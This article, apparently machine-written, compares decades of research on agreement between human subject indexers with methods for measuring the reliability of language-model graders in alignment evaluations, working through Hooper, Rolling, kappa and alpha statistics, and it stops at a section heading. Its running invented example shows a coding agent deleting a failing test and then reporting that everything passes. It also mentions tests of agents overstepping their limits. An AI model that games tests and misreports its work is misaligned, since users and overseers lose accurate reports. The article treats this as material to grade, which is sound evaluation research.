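# Measuring the Reliability of Language Model Graders with Research on Indexer Consistency

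## Subject indexing, model graders and what consistency means

Subject indexing means assigning terms to a document to describe what it is about or what it could be used for. Since the 1950s, researchers in library and information science have given the same documents to several trained indexers and measured how much their terms agree. Agreement is often low. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1984 review in which the published figures ranged from 4% to 84%. Such results fed a long argument over what agreement proves, since indexers can agree on a mistake, or disagree when each may have a defensible answer.

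AI researchers now face the same argument. Developers run alignment evaluations on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and agents. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended, for example whether it deceives, flatters its user or breaks the written specification of its behaviour. They can produce far more text than people have time to read. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two language models labelled 21,600 responses and three people checked a sample of 1,000. A language model used this way is a model grader, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder". Whether to trust its labels depends partly on agreement, which librarians have studied for about seventy years.

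### What an indexer does

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divided subject indexing into three stages in its standard 5963, *Documentation — Methods for examining documents, determining their subjects, and selecting indexing terms* (1985). The indexer examines the document and establishes its content, identifies the principal concepts, and expresses them in the terms of an indexing language. That language is usually a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of terms from which indexers must choose. The stages overlap in practice. ISO withdrew the standard in October 2024 and deleted its project for a revision in May 2025, but the three stages still describe the work adequately.

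One example is *Forschungsmoral in der qualitativen Sozial- und Gesundheitsforschung*, a book in the German National Library on scientific integrity in qualitative social and health research. In *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) list its six subject terms: empirical social science, research ethics, qualitative method, research process, public health research and moral action. The catalogue records only the terms, so we have to reconstruct how the librarian chose them.

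The indexer first examines the book. ISO advises against indexing from the title alone and recommends checking the list of contents, the introduction, the openings of chapters and the conclusion. This advice matters here because the title would hardly suggest "research process" as a separate topic.

Then the librarian decides which aspects to represent. The standard has a checklist for this: whether the subject contains an activity, whether it refers to particular methods, and whether the author takes a viewpoint unusual for the field. In this book the activity is research, the methods are qualitative and the viewpoint is ethical. Not every concept in the book needs a term, and the librarian chooses which to include based on what the index is for.

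The remaining step is to translate the subject into the vocabulary. The title's leading word, *Forschungsmoral* (roughly "research morals"), is not among the six terms, but two of them, *Wissenschaftsethik* (research ethics) and *Moralisches Handeln* (moral action), together cover the idea. The librarian chose from a list of 1.4 million entries, including names of people and places. Librarians had used 204,056 of these at least once for the scientific literature that Kähler and colleagues studied. The average record in their test set had about four terms.

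Two careful librarians could easily index this book differently. One might stop at four terms and leave out "research process" and "moral action". The two would then differ in exhaustivity, which is how many of a document's topics the indexing covers. Or one might choose "ethics" where the other chose "research ethics". That is a difference in specificity, which is how narrow the chosen term is compared with the narrowest one available. Libraries set their own policies on both, so a term that is correct under a policy of high exhaustivity can be an error under one of low exhaustivity, as Golub and colleagues point out.

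They also describe a more fundamental difference, between document-oriented and request-oriented indexing. Document-oriented indexing, the kind in the ISO standard, starts from what the text is about. In request-oriented indexing, the indexer starts by considering who might need the text and tries to anticipate the questions it could help them answer. For example, a librarian who pictured doctoral students planning interviews with patients might add a term that nobody summarising the book would think of.

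### What a model grader does

A model grader labels a transcript, which is the record of what an AI system wrote and did. It follows a rubric, a written statement of what to look for and how to label it. In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, to repair a function that fails one of its twelve tests. The agent tries two repairs, and neither works. It then deletes the failing test and tells the user that the function passes every test. Under the rubric, the grader should label the transcript "deceptive" if the final report would leave the user with a false belief about the work and the agent had the information to know this, and "not deceptive" otherwise.

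The grader receives the rubric and the transcript and returns a label, often with a short justification. Its steps are roughly the indexer's. It establishes the content (a deleted test, a reassuring report), picks out an aspect (what the user will now believe) and fits the finding to one of a few permitted labels. The case is less clear than it looks, because the report is literally true, since the function does pass every remaining test. One grader may consider only whether the report is literally true, while another may weigh what the user will take it to mean, and the rubric's wording does not quite rule out either reading.

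Graders give verdicts in three forms. The simplest is a label, as above, or a set of labels. A grader might label the same transcript "deleted a test", "did not disclose the deletion" and "overstated the result". A set of labels is the form closest to indexing, and exhaustivity and specificity apply directly to it. Exhaustivity is the number of faults the grader reports, and specificity is how precisely it describes them, so "deleted a test without disclosure" is more specific than "misconduct". Neither notion applies much to a single yes-or-no label.

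A grader can also return a score, such as a rating for honesty from 0 to 5. The choice of scale can affect the results. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and model ratings of material from six benchmarks on several scales, and found that they agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale.

The remaining form is a choice between two answers. For example, the grader reads two agents' reports on the same task and picks the more honest one. This removes the need to define what a score of "3" means, but the chosen report may still be dishonest. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) allowed for this problem in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, where a human expert compared pairs of code sets, the labels that people and models had attached to teachers' messages. The expert could pick one set or answer "both adequate" or "neither adequate", and gave each of those last two answers 27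 times in 855 comparisons.

### Consistency, reliability and validity

Inter-indexer consistency is agreement between different indexers on the same document. Intra-indexer consistency is one indexer's agreement with their own earlier indexing of the same document. Inter-grader and intra-grader consistency are the equivalent measures for model graders, and the two can differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), consistency within one grader was 86% and agreement between different graders was 76%, at a sampling temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's output). A team that only reran a single grader would have missed a good part of the disagreement.

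Both kinds of consistency bear on reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether the result measures what the researcher set out to measure. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) defines reliability as how well a model's individual judgments reflect the model's own "true" judgment. A grader that called the deleted-test transcript "not deceptive" on every run would be perfectly reliable by that definition, even if that label were wrong.

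Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, gives the example of indexers who rely too much on titles and so produce consistent but bad indexing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in two model graders that companies already use in production. Their consistency was above 0.95, but they showed severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

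The obvious way to test validity is to compare the labels with a gold standard, a set of labels that researchers treat as correct for the test. Golub and colleagues explain that, for indexing, this assumes the set contains every term the document should have and no others. They doubt that such a set exists, because knowing the one best set of terms would require knowing every request that users will ever make of the catalogue.

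In tests at the German National Library, the ranking of automatic indexing methods depended on how their terms were judged. Kähler and colleagues compared several methods with the librarians' terms on the task of indexing books from their titles. A conventionally trained classifier scored 0.467 on F1, a measure that balances missing terms against wrong ones, and a method that combined several language models scored 0.382. The library's subject experts then rated suggestions by how useful each would be as a search query for finding the book. When useful terms the librarians had not assigned received partial credit, the order reversed, with the language models at 0.576 and the classifier at 0.530. The experts rated each method on a different sample of 500 to 600 documents, so the exact margin is somewhat uncertain. But rankings had also changed with the method of judging in a public contest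 a year earlier. The system described in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (Kluge and Kähler, 2025) came fourth when scored against existing catalogue terms and first when indexing experts judged it.

### How far the comparison holds

Indexers and model graders both apply a written scheme to a text without an answer key. The tasks otherwise differ in ways that limit how much of the research on one applies to the other.

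The most obvious difference between indexers and graders is the number of options they choose from. An indexer picks a handful of terms from many thousands, so two indexers who chose at random would almost never agree. Two graders who chose between "deceptive" and "not deceptive" by coin toss would agree half the time. Raw agreement of 60% would therefore be a good result for indexers (only 18 of the 57 studies in the 1984 review got above 50%) but a poor one for graders, which is why measures of agreement have to allow for chance. The study by Liu and colleagues is an intermediate case. Its three human coders and five language models chose from 72 codes and gave each message about two, leaving about 97% of the codes unused for any one message. A measure that counted it as agreement when two coders both left out a code would have made almost any coders look consistent.

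Intra-grader consistency is far easier to measure with a model than with a librarian. A librarian who indexes the same book twice may remember the first attempt, whereas a model that keeps no memory between sessions can grade the same transcript a hundred times. Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time under identical conditions and got the same codes for between 71.1% and 99.2% of messages, depending on the model. Such consistency is easy to overrate, because reruns reveal random variation but not a bias that is the same in every run.

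A librarian is the same person on Monday and Tuesday, but it is less obvious what counts as the same model grader. Changing the temperature or prompt wording alters the effective evaluator, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* puts it, so the grader is the combination of model version, prompt and settings. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, therefore advises researchers to report all of these and keep them fixed for every system they compare.

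Index terms exist so that people can find documents, and ISO recommends testing them by searching with them where possible, then counting how many of the relevant documents are retrieved and how many of the retrieved documents are relevant. Alignment evaluations usually have no equivalent outside check. Unless the researchers planted the deception themselves, the grader's label is the measurement, and no later event will show that it was wrong.

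Indexing research therefore applies best to rubrics with many labels, and its percentages are not directly comparable with those from yes-or-no grading. Its argument about what agreement proves is more useful than the percentages.

### What researchers have already carried over

Searches of preprint archives and the open web, using several wordings, found no published work that applies research on indexer consistency to model graders. The nearest match is the study by Liu and colleagues. Its task is close to indexing with a small vocabulary, but it cites no studies of indexers.

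Many papers instead use language models to do the indexing. *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), the contest that Kluge and Kähler entered, tested systems built on language models against the catalogue of a German technical library. In *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment*, Chow, Kao and Li had ChatGPT write Library of Congress subject headings for theses, and concluded that human cataloguers are still essential for checking the headings' validity, exhaustivity and specificity. They apply indexers' terms to a model's output, but the model is the indexer and people are the graders.

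Two neighbouring fields already contribute to the study of model graders. One is the evaluation of search systems, which relies on relevance judgments, or decisions about whether a document answers a search request. Researchers there studied disagreement between human assessors for decades and now study the same questions with language models as the assessors. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) summarises this history. The other field is the theory of psychological and educational testing, which supplies the method of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) and the statistic for repeated grading in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. Indexing research adds long experience with tasks where the grader must choose several labels from a long list and the right number of labels is disputed.

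Across these literatures, researchers have taken four views of what agreement shows:

- Agreement is usable evidence of quality, because indexers or graders who work correctly will tend to agree, and low agreement is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong.
- Graders can agree and still be wrong, because a shared bad habit produces agreement just as well as shared competence does.
- Some items have no single correct label, since a rubric can admit several reasonable readings, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue.
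- Disagreement over individual items rarely changes which system ranks higher, so labels too noisy to settle a single case may still be good enough to compare two systems.

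## How agreement between graders is calculated

All four views start from a figure for agreement, and that figure depends heavily on the formula. If two graders read the same 100 transcripts, and each flags five as deceptive, including two that both flag, their agreement is 94% by one common formula, 40% by another, 25% by a third, and 0.37 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. All four figures are calculated correctly, but the formulas differ in whether they count the transcripts that neither grader flagged and whether they subtract the agreement expected by chance.

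### Hooper's and Rolling's measures

Suppose one indexer gives a book eight terms, another gives it six, and four terms appear on both lists. Write A and B for the two counts and C for the shared terms. Hooper's measure divides the shared terms by all the distinct terms that either indexer used:

H = C / (A + B − C) = 4 / (8 + 6 − 4) = 40%

The subtraction is there because A + B counts every shared term twice. Rolling's measure divides twice the shared terms by the sum of the two counts:

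R = 2C / (A + B) = 8 / 14 = 57%

Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish review of these formulas, credits the first to Rodgers and Hooper in the 1960s and the second to Rolling in 1981. Researchers in other fields call Hooper's measure the Jaccard coefficient and Rolling's the Dice coefficient. Kipp (2009), in *Exploring Inter Tagger Consistency Measures*, uses the Jaccard name for both measures, although it matches only Hooper's. It is therefore safer to check which formula a study used than to rely on the name it gives.

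For a single document, either figure gives the other. Write s for C / (A + B). Dividing the top and bottom of Hooper's fraction by A + B gives H = s / (1 − s), and so s = H / (1 + H). Rolling's measure is 2s, which means that

R = 2H / (1 + H)

With H at 0.40, this gives 0.80 / 1.40, or 57% again. Rolling's figure is always higher than Hooper's unless both are 0% or 100%. The gap is widest, at about 17 percentage points, when Hooper's figure is near 41%, which is close to the 40% in the example. The formula does not work for averages. If two indexers agree completely on one book and not at all on another, both measures average 50%, but the formula would convert Hooper's 50% to 67%.

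A difference in exhaustivity alone lowers the highest possible score on both measures. Even if all six of the second indexer's terms were among the first indexer's eight, Hooper's measure would reach only 75% and Rolling's 86%. A reader can't tell from either score whether the indexers disagreed about the subject or only about how many topics to cover.

Iivonen describes an asymmetric calculation that divides the number of shared terms by the length of each indexer's list, which here gives 4/8, or 50%, for one indexer and 4/6, or 67%, for the other. When one list is a gold standard, such as a librarian's terms used to test a machine's, these two figures are recall (the share of correct terms that the other list includes) and precision (the share of the other list that is correct). For a single book, their harmonic mean is Rolling's measure, which is the same as F1, the score in the German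 National Library's tests. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* traces F1 back to the ecological statistics of Dice and Sørensen in the 1940s.

### Groups of indexers, important terms and near-synonyms

With more than two people, one person can greatly change the average of either measure over all pairs. Iivonen gives the example of a book on industrial disputes at the Finnish company Enso-Gutzeit, to which four indexers assigned three, five, three and two terms. By Hooper's measure, the first and second indexers agreed at 33.3% and the second and third at 60%, and no other pair shared a term. The average for the first three indexers is 31.1%. Adding the fourth halves it to 15.6%, because the fourth indexer is in three of the six pairs and shares no terms with anyone.

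Rolling's formula for a group is stricter. It multiplies the number of terms that every indexer chose by the number of indexers, then divides by the combined number of terms in all their lists. The result for this book is zero. Iivonen points out that it would also be zero if nine indexers out of ten chose identical terms and the tenth chose none of them. Rolling's second version gives partial credit for terms that only some of the group share, and its result for this book is slightly above 15.6%.

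The fourth indexer also appears isolated partly because terms are compared letter by letter. That indexer chose *työriidat* (labour disputes) where two others chose *työtaistelut* (industrial action), and a reader looking for the book might well treat those as one subject. Three other measures address different parts of these problems.

Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, gave more credit for agreement on important terms. They used fuzzy sets, in which an item can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. A simplified version replaces the counts in Hooper's formula with sums of weights. In the example of eight and six terms, suppose four of the ten distinct terms are central to the book and have a weight of 1, and the other six have a weight of 0.25, for a total of 5.5. If the indexers share the four central terms, agreement is 4 / 5.5, or 73%. If they share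 four of the minor terms instead, it is 1 / 5.5, or 18%. Hooper's formula gives 40% in both cases. For model graders, the weights could represent the severity of a fault, so that agreement on a deleted test would count for more than agreement on a boastful summary. Someone has to choose the weights, though, and the result depends on them.

To give credit for related terms, Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, represented each indexer's choices as a vector, a list of numbers with one place for each term in the vocabulary, and took the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With a 1 for each chosen term and a 0 elsewhere, the cosine is C / √(AB), or 58% in the running example, which is close to Rolling's figure. Related terms get credit when their places are also filled in, using a thesaurus, a controlled vocabulary that records which terms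 are related. Suppose one indexer assigns only "ethics" and another only "research ethics". The plain cosine is 0. If each vector also gets 0.5 for the related term, the vectors become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the cosine rises to 0.8. With 0.25 instead, it would be 0.47, so this measure also depends on a choice that cannot be determined from the data.

For large groups, Wolfram and Olson (2013), in *A Method for Comparing Large Scale Inter-indexer Consistency Using IR Modeling*, first presented at a conference in 2007, represented each indexer's terms as a vector and measured its distance from a central vector. For 100 indexers, this requires 100 distances instead of 4,950 pairwise comparisons. Wolfram, Olson and Bloom (2009), in *Measuring consistency for multiple taggers using vector space modeling*, showed that the method was workable on a large collection of tags that users had attached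 to scholarly articles. With a panel of model graders, however, the average distance can hide a split. If half the panel uses one set of labels and half uses another, every grader is equally far from the centre, and the average alone does not reveal the two groups. The pairwise Jaccard measure that Kipp also tested would show them if someone looked at the individual pairs.

### Agreement by chance

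None of the indexing measures subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe). Po is the share of items to which two graders gave the same label. Pe is the share on which they would match by chance, if each grader used each label at the same rate but assigned the labels without looking at the items. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

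Correcting for chance matters most when there are few labels. If two graders have a raw agreement of 60% and both use all the labels equally often, chance agreement with two labels is 50% and kappa is only 0.20. With five labels, chance agreement is 20% and kappa is 0.50. With 72, the number of codes in Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, chance agreement on a single code would be 1.4% and kappa would be 0.59, almost the same as raw agreement. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* used raw agreement as the kappa value because it had so many categories.

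Correcting for chance agreement makes almost no difference in subject indexing. Two indexers who each drew four terms at random from the 204,056 in use at the German National Library would share a term about once in 13,000 books. This is why indexing researchers could manage without kappa. Real indexers do not draw terms evenly, though, and the correction would matter for a heading that goes on most records.

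Chance agreement depends on how evenly graders use the labels, rather than on how many labels the rubric lists. If two graders each apply the same label, out of thirty, to 95% of transcripts, chance agreement is above 90%. Label use in alignment evaluations is often this uneven.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that graders gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels paired at random from the whole dataset. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that alpha works with any number of graders, with missing labels, and with scales from unordered categories to measured quantities. Kappa works with only two graders, who must both label every item.

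Alpha and kappa also differ in how they treat graders who are not equally strict. Alpha pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, while kappa uses each grader's own rate. Suppose one grader flags 20 of 100 transcripts, another flags five, and all five are among the 20. Kappa is 0.35 and alpha is 0.32. Kappa is higher because it expects less chance agreement when graders flag at different rates, which partly offsets the disagreement caused by those different rates. The gap is small here, but because of it kappa should not be the only check when one grader may be too lenient.

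### Sets of labels

Alpha is particularly useful for graders that return several labels, because the researcher can choose how to measure disagreement between two sets. Suppose one grader gives the transcript of the deleted test three labels, "deleted a test", "did not disclose the deletion" and "overstated the result", and another gives it only the first two. If only identical sets count as agreement, the graders disagree completely. Other distances give partial credit:

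- Jaccard distance is 1 minus Hooper's measure. The graders share two labels of three, so the distance is 1/3.
- MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) multiplies Hooper's measure by a factor: 1 for identical sets, 2/3 when one set contains the other, 1/3 when the sets overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 when they share nothing. Here the similarity is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the distance is 5/9.
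- Hamming distance is the share of the entire list on which the graders differ. On a list of 30 labels it is only 1/30, because the 27 labels that neither grader used count as agreement.

To get alpha, a researcher averages the chosen distance over pairs of label sets for the same transcript, then over label sets paired at random. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.75, alpha would be 1 − 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.60. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which describes a collection of recorded speech, used alpha with MASI because listeners could assign several emotions to one recording and the number of listeners varied. However, alphas from different distances are not comparable. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) found that the acceptable level of alpha varies greatly with the task and the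 distance, and that a badly chosen distance can hide real agreement.

If neither grader reports a fault in a transcript, both sets are empty and Hooper's fraction is 0 / 0. This rarely happens in indexing, where nearly every document gets at least one term. The natural convention is to count two empty sets as perfect agreement, but this includes joint absences, which a researcher may have chosen Hooper's measure to exclude. It also makes the average high when most transcripts are clean, however the graders treat the faulty ones. Alpha partly corrects for this, because randomly paired sets will mostly be empty too, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

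*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows how much the length of the label list can affect raw agreement. Three annotators labelled four sentences from news articles using 31 types of bias. Raw agreement on the Hamming basis was 0.914, but a chance-corrected coefficient closely related to alpha was 0.232. The annotators had not used 20 of the 31 types. Removing those 20 lowered raw agreement to 0.758 but left the corrected figure at 0.232. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. A team that reports raw agreement could raise it by adding irrelevant labels to the rubric.

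A single corrected figure can also obscure large differences in agreement between labels. Menzner and Leidner prove that their overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate labels, where a label with frequency p has a weight of 2p(1 − p). A label that applies to half the transcripts therefore counts about 25 times as much as one that applies to 1% of them. If "too wordy" is a common label in a rubric and "deceived the user" is a rare one, the overall figure would mostly reflect agreement about wordiness. In their example, the coefficients for individual labels ranged from −0.125 for "political bias" to 1 for "faulty analogy". Separate figures for each label are therefore worth reporting. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) does this in a study of chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis.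 Kappa between the model graders and the human consensus averaged 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across individual pairs of grader and criterion.

### When faults are rare

The two graders from the opening example each flagged five transcripts of 100. Both flagged the same two, each flagged three that the other passed, and neither flagged the remaining 92. They gave the same verdict on 94 transcripts. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so

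κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

To apply the indexing measures, treat each grader's flagged transcripts as a list of terms, so that A and B are 5 and C is 2. Hooper's measure is 2 / 8, or 25%, and Rolling's is 4 / 10, or 40%. The 92 clean transcripts appear in neither formula. Changing their number, with the flags left exactly as they were, shows what this means:

| Transcripts read | Neither grader flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rolling | Hooper |
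|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 70% | 0.20 | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 | 40% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 992 | 99.4% | 0.40 | 40% | 25% |

Raw agreement climbs towards 100% although the graders have become no better at spotting deception. Kappa climbs too, but it levels off at Rolling's figure. To see why, write a for the transcripts that both graders flagged, b and c for those that only one of them flagged, and d for those that neither did. Kappa then works out as

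κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When the top and bottom are divided by d, the terms without d vanish as d grows, which leaves 2a / (2a + b + c). This is Rolling's measure, since a is C and 2a + b + c is A + B. The glossary entry *f measure* notes the same convergence, and *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives it for the case where only one of the two graders flags anything the other does not. So the indexers' measure and the statisticians' measure give nearly the same result when faults are rare and there are many transcripts.

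Whether graders should get credit for agreeing that something is absent depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner contrast two cases. People who look at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck will all agree that it shows no other animal, but that agreement is uninformative. Engineers who leave most boxes unticked on an aircraft inspection list have checked for each possible defect, so their agreement that a part is sound is informative. Similarly, when two graders label a transcript "not deceptive", their agreement is informative if the transcript offered a real opportunity to deceive, but not if it is a request for a pasta recipe.

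The indexing measures also depend on which label is treated as the index term. Applied to the clean verdicts in the example, Hooper's measure would be 92 / 98, or 94%. The measures are informative only for the rarer label, which is not always the fault verdict. *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests models with prompts written to make them fail, points out that label frequencies become extremely lopsided when the model under test is weak. Nearly every response is then a failure, so agreement needs to be checked on the few passes.

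These figures are also unstable because there are so few flags. If the two graders had shared three flags instead of two, kappa would have been 0.58 and Hooper's measure 43%. With one shared flag, they would have been 0.16 and 11%. A kappa given to two decimal places looks far more precise than five flags can justify, so it needs a confidence interval.

### Agreement of 98% and a kappa of zero

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had two people check 100 moral dilemmas that a language model had reworded. One question was whether the rewording had changed the intended feature of the text. One reviewer answered yes for all 100, and the other for 98. They agreed 98% of the time, and kappa was 0.00. The formula leaves no other possibility. Chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02, which is also 98%, so the numerator is zero. The same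 thing happens whenever one grader gives every item the same label and the other does not. Alpha was no help, at −0.01.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva put this down to the "kappa paradox", the statisticians' name for high agreement with a low kappa when one label dominates. That is right, but it would be a mistake to conclude that kappa should simply have been higher. On the same 100 texts, the reviewers agreed 94% of the time about whether a text passed every check, and kappa was −0.02. One of them had failed one text and the other five. With six disagreements in total, they cannot have failed a single text in common. The graders in the invented example also agreed on 94 items of 100, but they shared two flags and had a kappa of 0.37. Kappa picked up a real difference that raw agreement missed. The two reviewers may be perfectly competent, but their data contain no sign that they can recognise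 the same failure.

A kappa of zero can be a serious warning about a model grader. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked a model to grade whether other models' explanations accurately described their own code, and one of the researchers checked the grades by hand. The grader and the researcher agreed on 102 of 105 responses from recent models (97%), but kappa was 0.000. The grader had called every explanation accurate, as a program that always printed "accurate" would, and so missed all three inaccurate ones.

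On an earlier set of models, the same grader, using the same rubric, matched the human labels on 86 of 90 responses about child welfare, with a kappa of 0.84. Raw agreement was slightly lower than on the newer models, but kappa was far higher because the earlier sample contained more inaccurate explanations. Zhang and Coston also chose a separate sample of 45 responses from the newer models for their unusual methods and hard-to-score cases. The grader matched the human labels on 43 of these, with a kappa of 0.646. When faults are rare, the best remedy seems to be to find more of them, or choose cases where they are likely, before testing the grader. However, the resulting kappa describes the chosen sample and will not carry over to ordinary transcripts.

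In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, one model grader's kappa against human labels was 0.85 for improper reading of files, 0.37 for failure to follow instructions, −0.01 for damage to the computing environment, and −0.02 for overuse of resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity explains why a few disagreements could have such an effect, but a negative kappa on very rare violations usually also means that the grader and the humans flagged none of the same cases. The grader's average kappa of 0.30 obscures the differences between the four results, and it would have been more useful to report how many cases both the grader and the humans flagged.

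### Replacements for kappa

Some researchers don't use kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of ways to reduce bias in model graders, omits it for this reason. For one set of 200 items, it reports raw agreement of 98.0% and two substitutes for kappa, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) at 0.960 and Gwet's AC1 at 0.976. In the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, the researchers also expected one label to dominate, but they chose kappa over F1 for that reason.

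The substitutes are less useful than they appear. PABAK sets chance agreement at 0.5 whatever the data, so for yes-or-no labels it always equals 2Po − 1, which is the raw agreement Po on a different scale. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the two graders' average rate of flagging. In the rare-fault example, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93.

Replacing one of the two graders with a useless one that never flags anything raises raw agreement from 94% to 95%, PABAK from 0.88 to 0.90 and AC1 from 0.93 to 0.95. Kappa, Hooper's measure and Rolling's measure all fall to zero. Menzner and Leidner found a related effect in simulations where annotators labelled at random and each label applied a fifth of the time. AC1 averaged 0.529, while the coefficient related to alpha was close to zero.

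Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose the main measure before seeing the results and publish raw agreement and label frequencies beside it. They do not conclude that any one of these measures is best. Alignment evaluations are usually meant to find rare faults, so a high AC1 should not be taken as reassurance. Reporting the four counts a, b, c and d may be most informative, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

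### Scores and choices between two answers

Plain kappa is too strict for scores because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 0 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more heavily. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the quadratic form, in which the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a difference of five points is penalized 25 times as heavily as a difference of one. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

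Even weighted kappa can be low despite close agreement when one label dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell on one value. Where a measure in the same study had values spread across its range, weighted kappa was 0.85 to 0.91.

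Correlation is a common alternative to agreement when graders give scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, stresses that correlation shows whether a grader puts items in the same order as the experts, while agreement shows whether it gives them the same label. A grader that always scores one point above the expert has a perfect correlation but no exact matches. The extra point is harmless if the scores are only used to rank systems, but not if a release requires an average honesty score of at least 4.

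Li and colleagues also list the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, among the measures for graders that choose between two answers. A win rate is a poor guide to agreement, which has to be checked pair by pair. Two graders can each prefer system X in 50 of 100 pairs and still disagree about every pair.

Even then, kappa depends on how the researcher records the choices. Suppose two graders each prefer system X in 95 pairs of 100 and agree on 94 pairs. If the labels are "X" and "Y", chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is 0.37, as in the rare-fault example. If the researcher randomized the order of the answers and used the labels "first answer" and "second answer", each label applies to about half the pairs, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is about 0.88 for the same judgments. The higher kappa shows that the graders respond to the content of the answers, while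 the lower kappa shows that they agree only moderately on when Y is better. A report should therefore state which labels it used.

| Grader's output | Suitable measure | What the measure hides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label, both answers common | Kappa for two graders, alpha for more | Which grader is stricter |
| Yes-or-no label, one answer rare | The four counts, with Rolling's or Hooper's measure for the rare answer and kappa beside it | Rolling and Hooper: agreement that an item is clean. Kappa: how few cases the figure rests on |
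| One label from several categories | Kappa or alpha | Which categories the graders confuse |
| Set of labels from a short list | Alpha with Jaccard or MASI distance, and kappa for each label | Alpha: poor agreement on rare but serious labels. Separate kappas: labels that tend to occur together |
| Set of terms from a very large vocabulary | Hooper's or Rolling's measure for each document | Near-synonyms, the importance of terms and differences in exhaustivity |
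| Score on a scale | Quadratic-weighted kappa, or alpha with a distance suited to the scale | Whether the graders differ slightly on many items or greatly on a few |
| Ranking by score | Rank correlation | A grader that is consistently too generous or too harsh |
| Choice between two answers | Raw agreement pair by pair, with the order randomised, and kappa with its labels stated | Whether both answers were bad |
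| Any output from a large panel | Alpha, or average distance from a central vector | Rival camps within the panel |

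## How much human indexers disagree, and on what

In Markey's 1984 review, cited by Golub and colleagues, agreement between indexers ranged from 4% to 84%. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, separated earlier results by type of vocabulary. When indexers chose their own words, agreement ranged from 4% to 67% and averaged about 27%. When they used a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of terms, it ranged from 13% to 70% and averaged about 44%. A controlled vocabulary helps, but indexers using one still tend to disagree on more than half of their terms.

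Some of this spread comes from how researchers ran the studies. *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) lists tests with three to 63 indexers, some students and some professionals, on material ranging from three abstracts to 3,307 books. Some researchers counted a match when two indexers picked out the same concept, while others required the same term. This choice affects the measured agreement. *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment* (Iivonen, 1990) compared indexers from several organisations and found that agreement was low throughout but clearly different for terms, concepts and aspects. Indexers who know that someone will check their work may also behave differently from usual.

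### Documents that indexers handled twice

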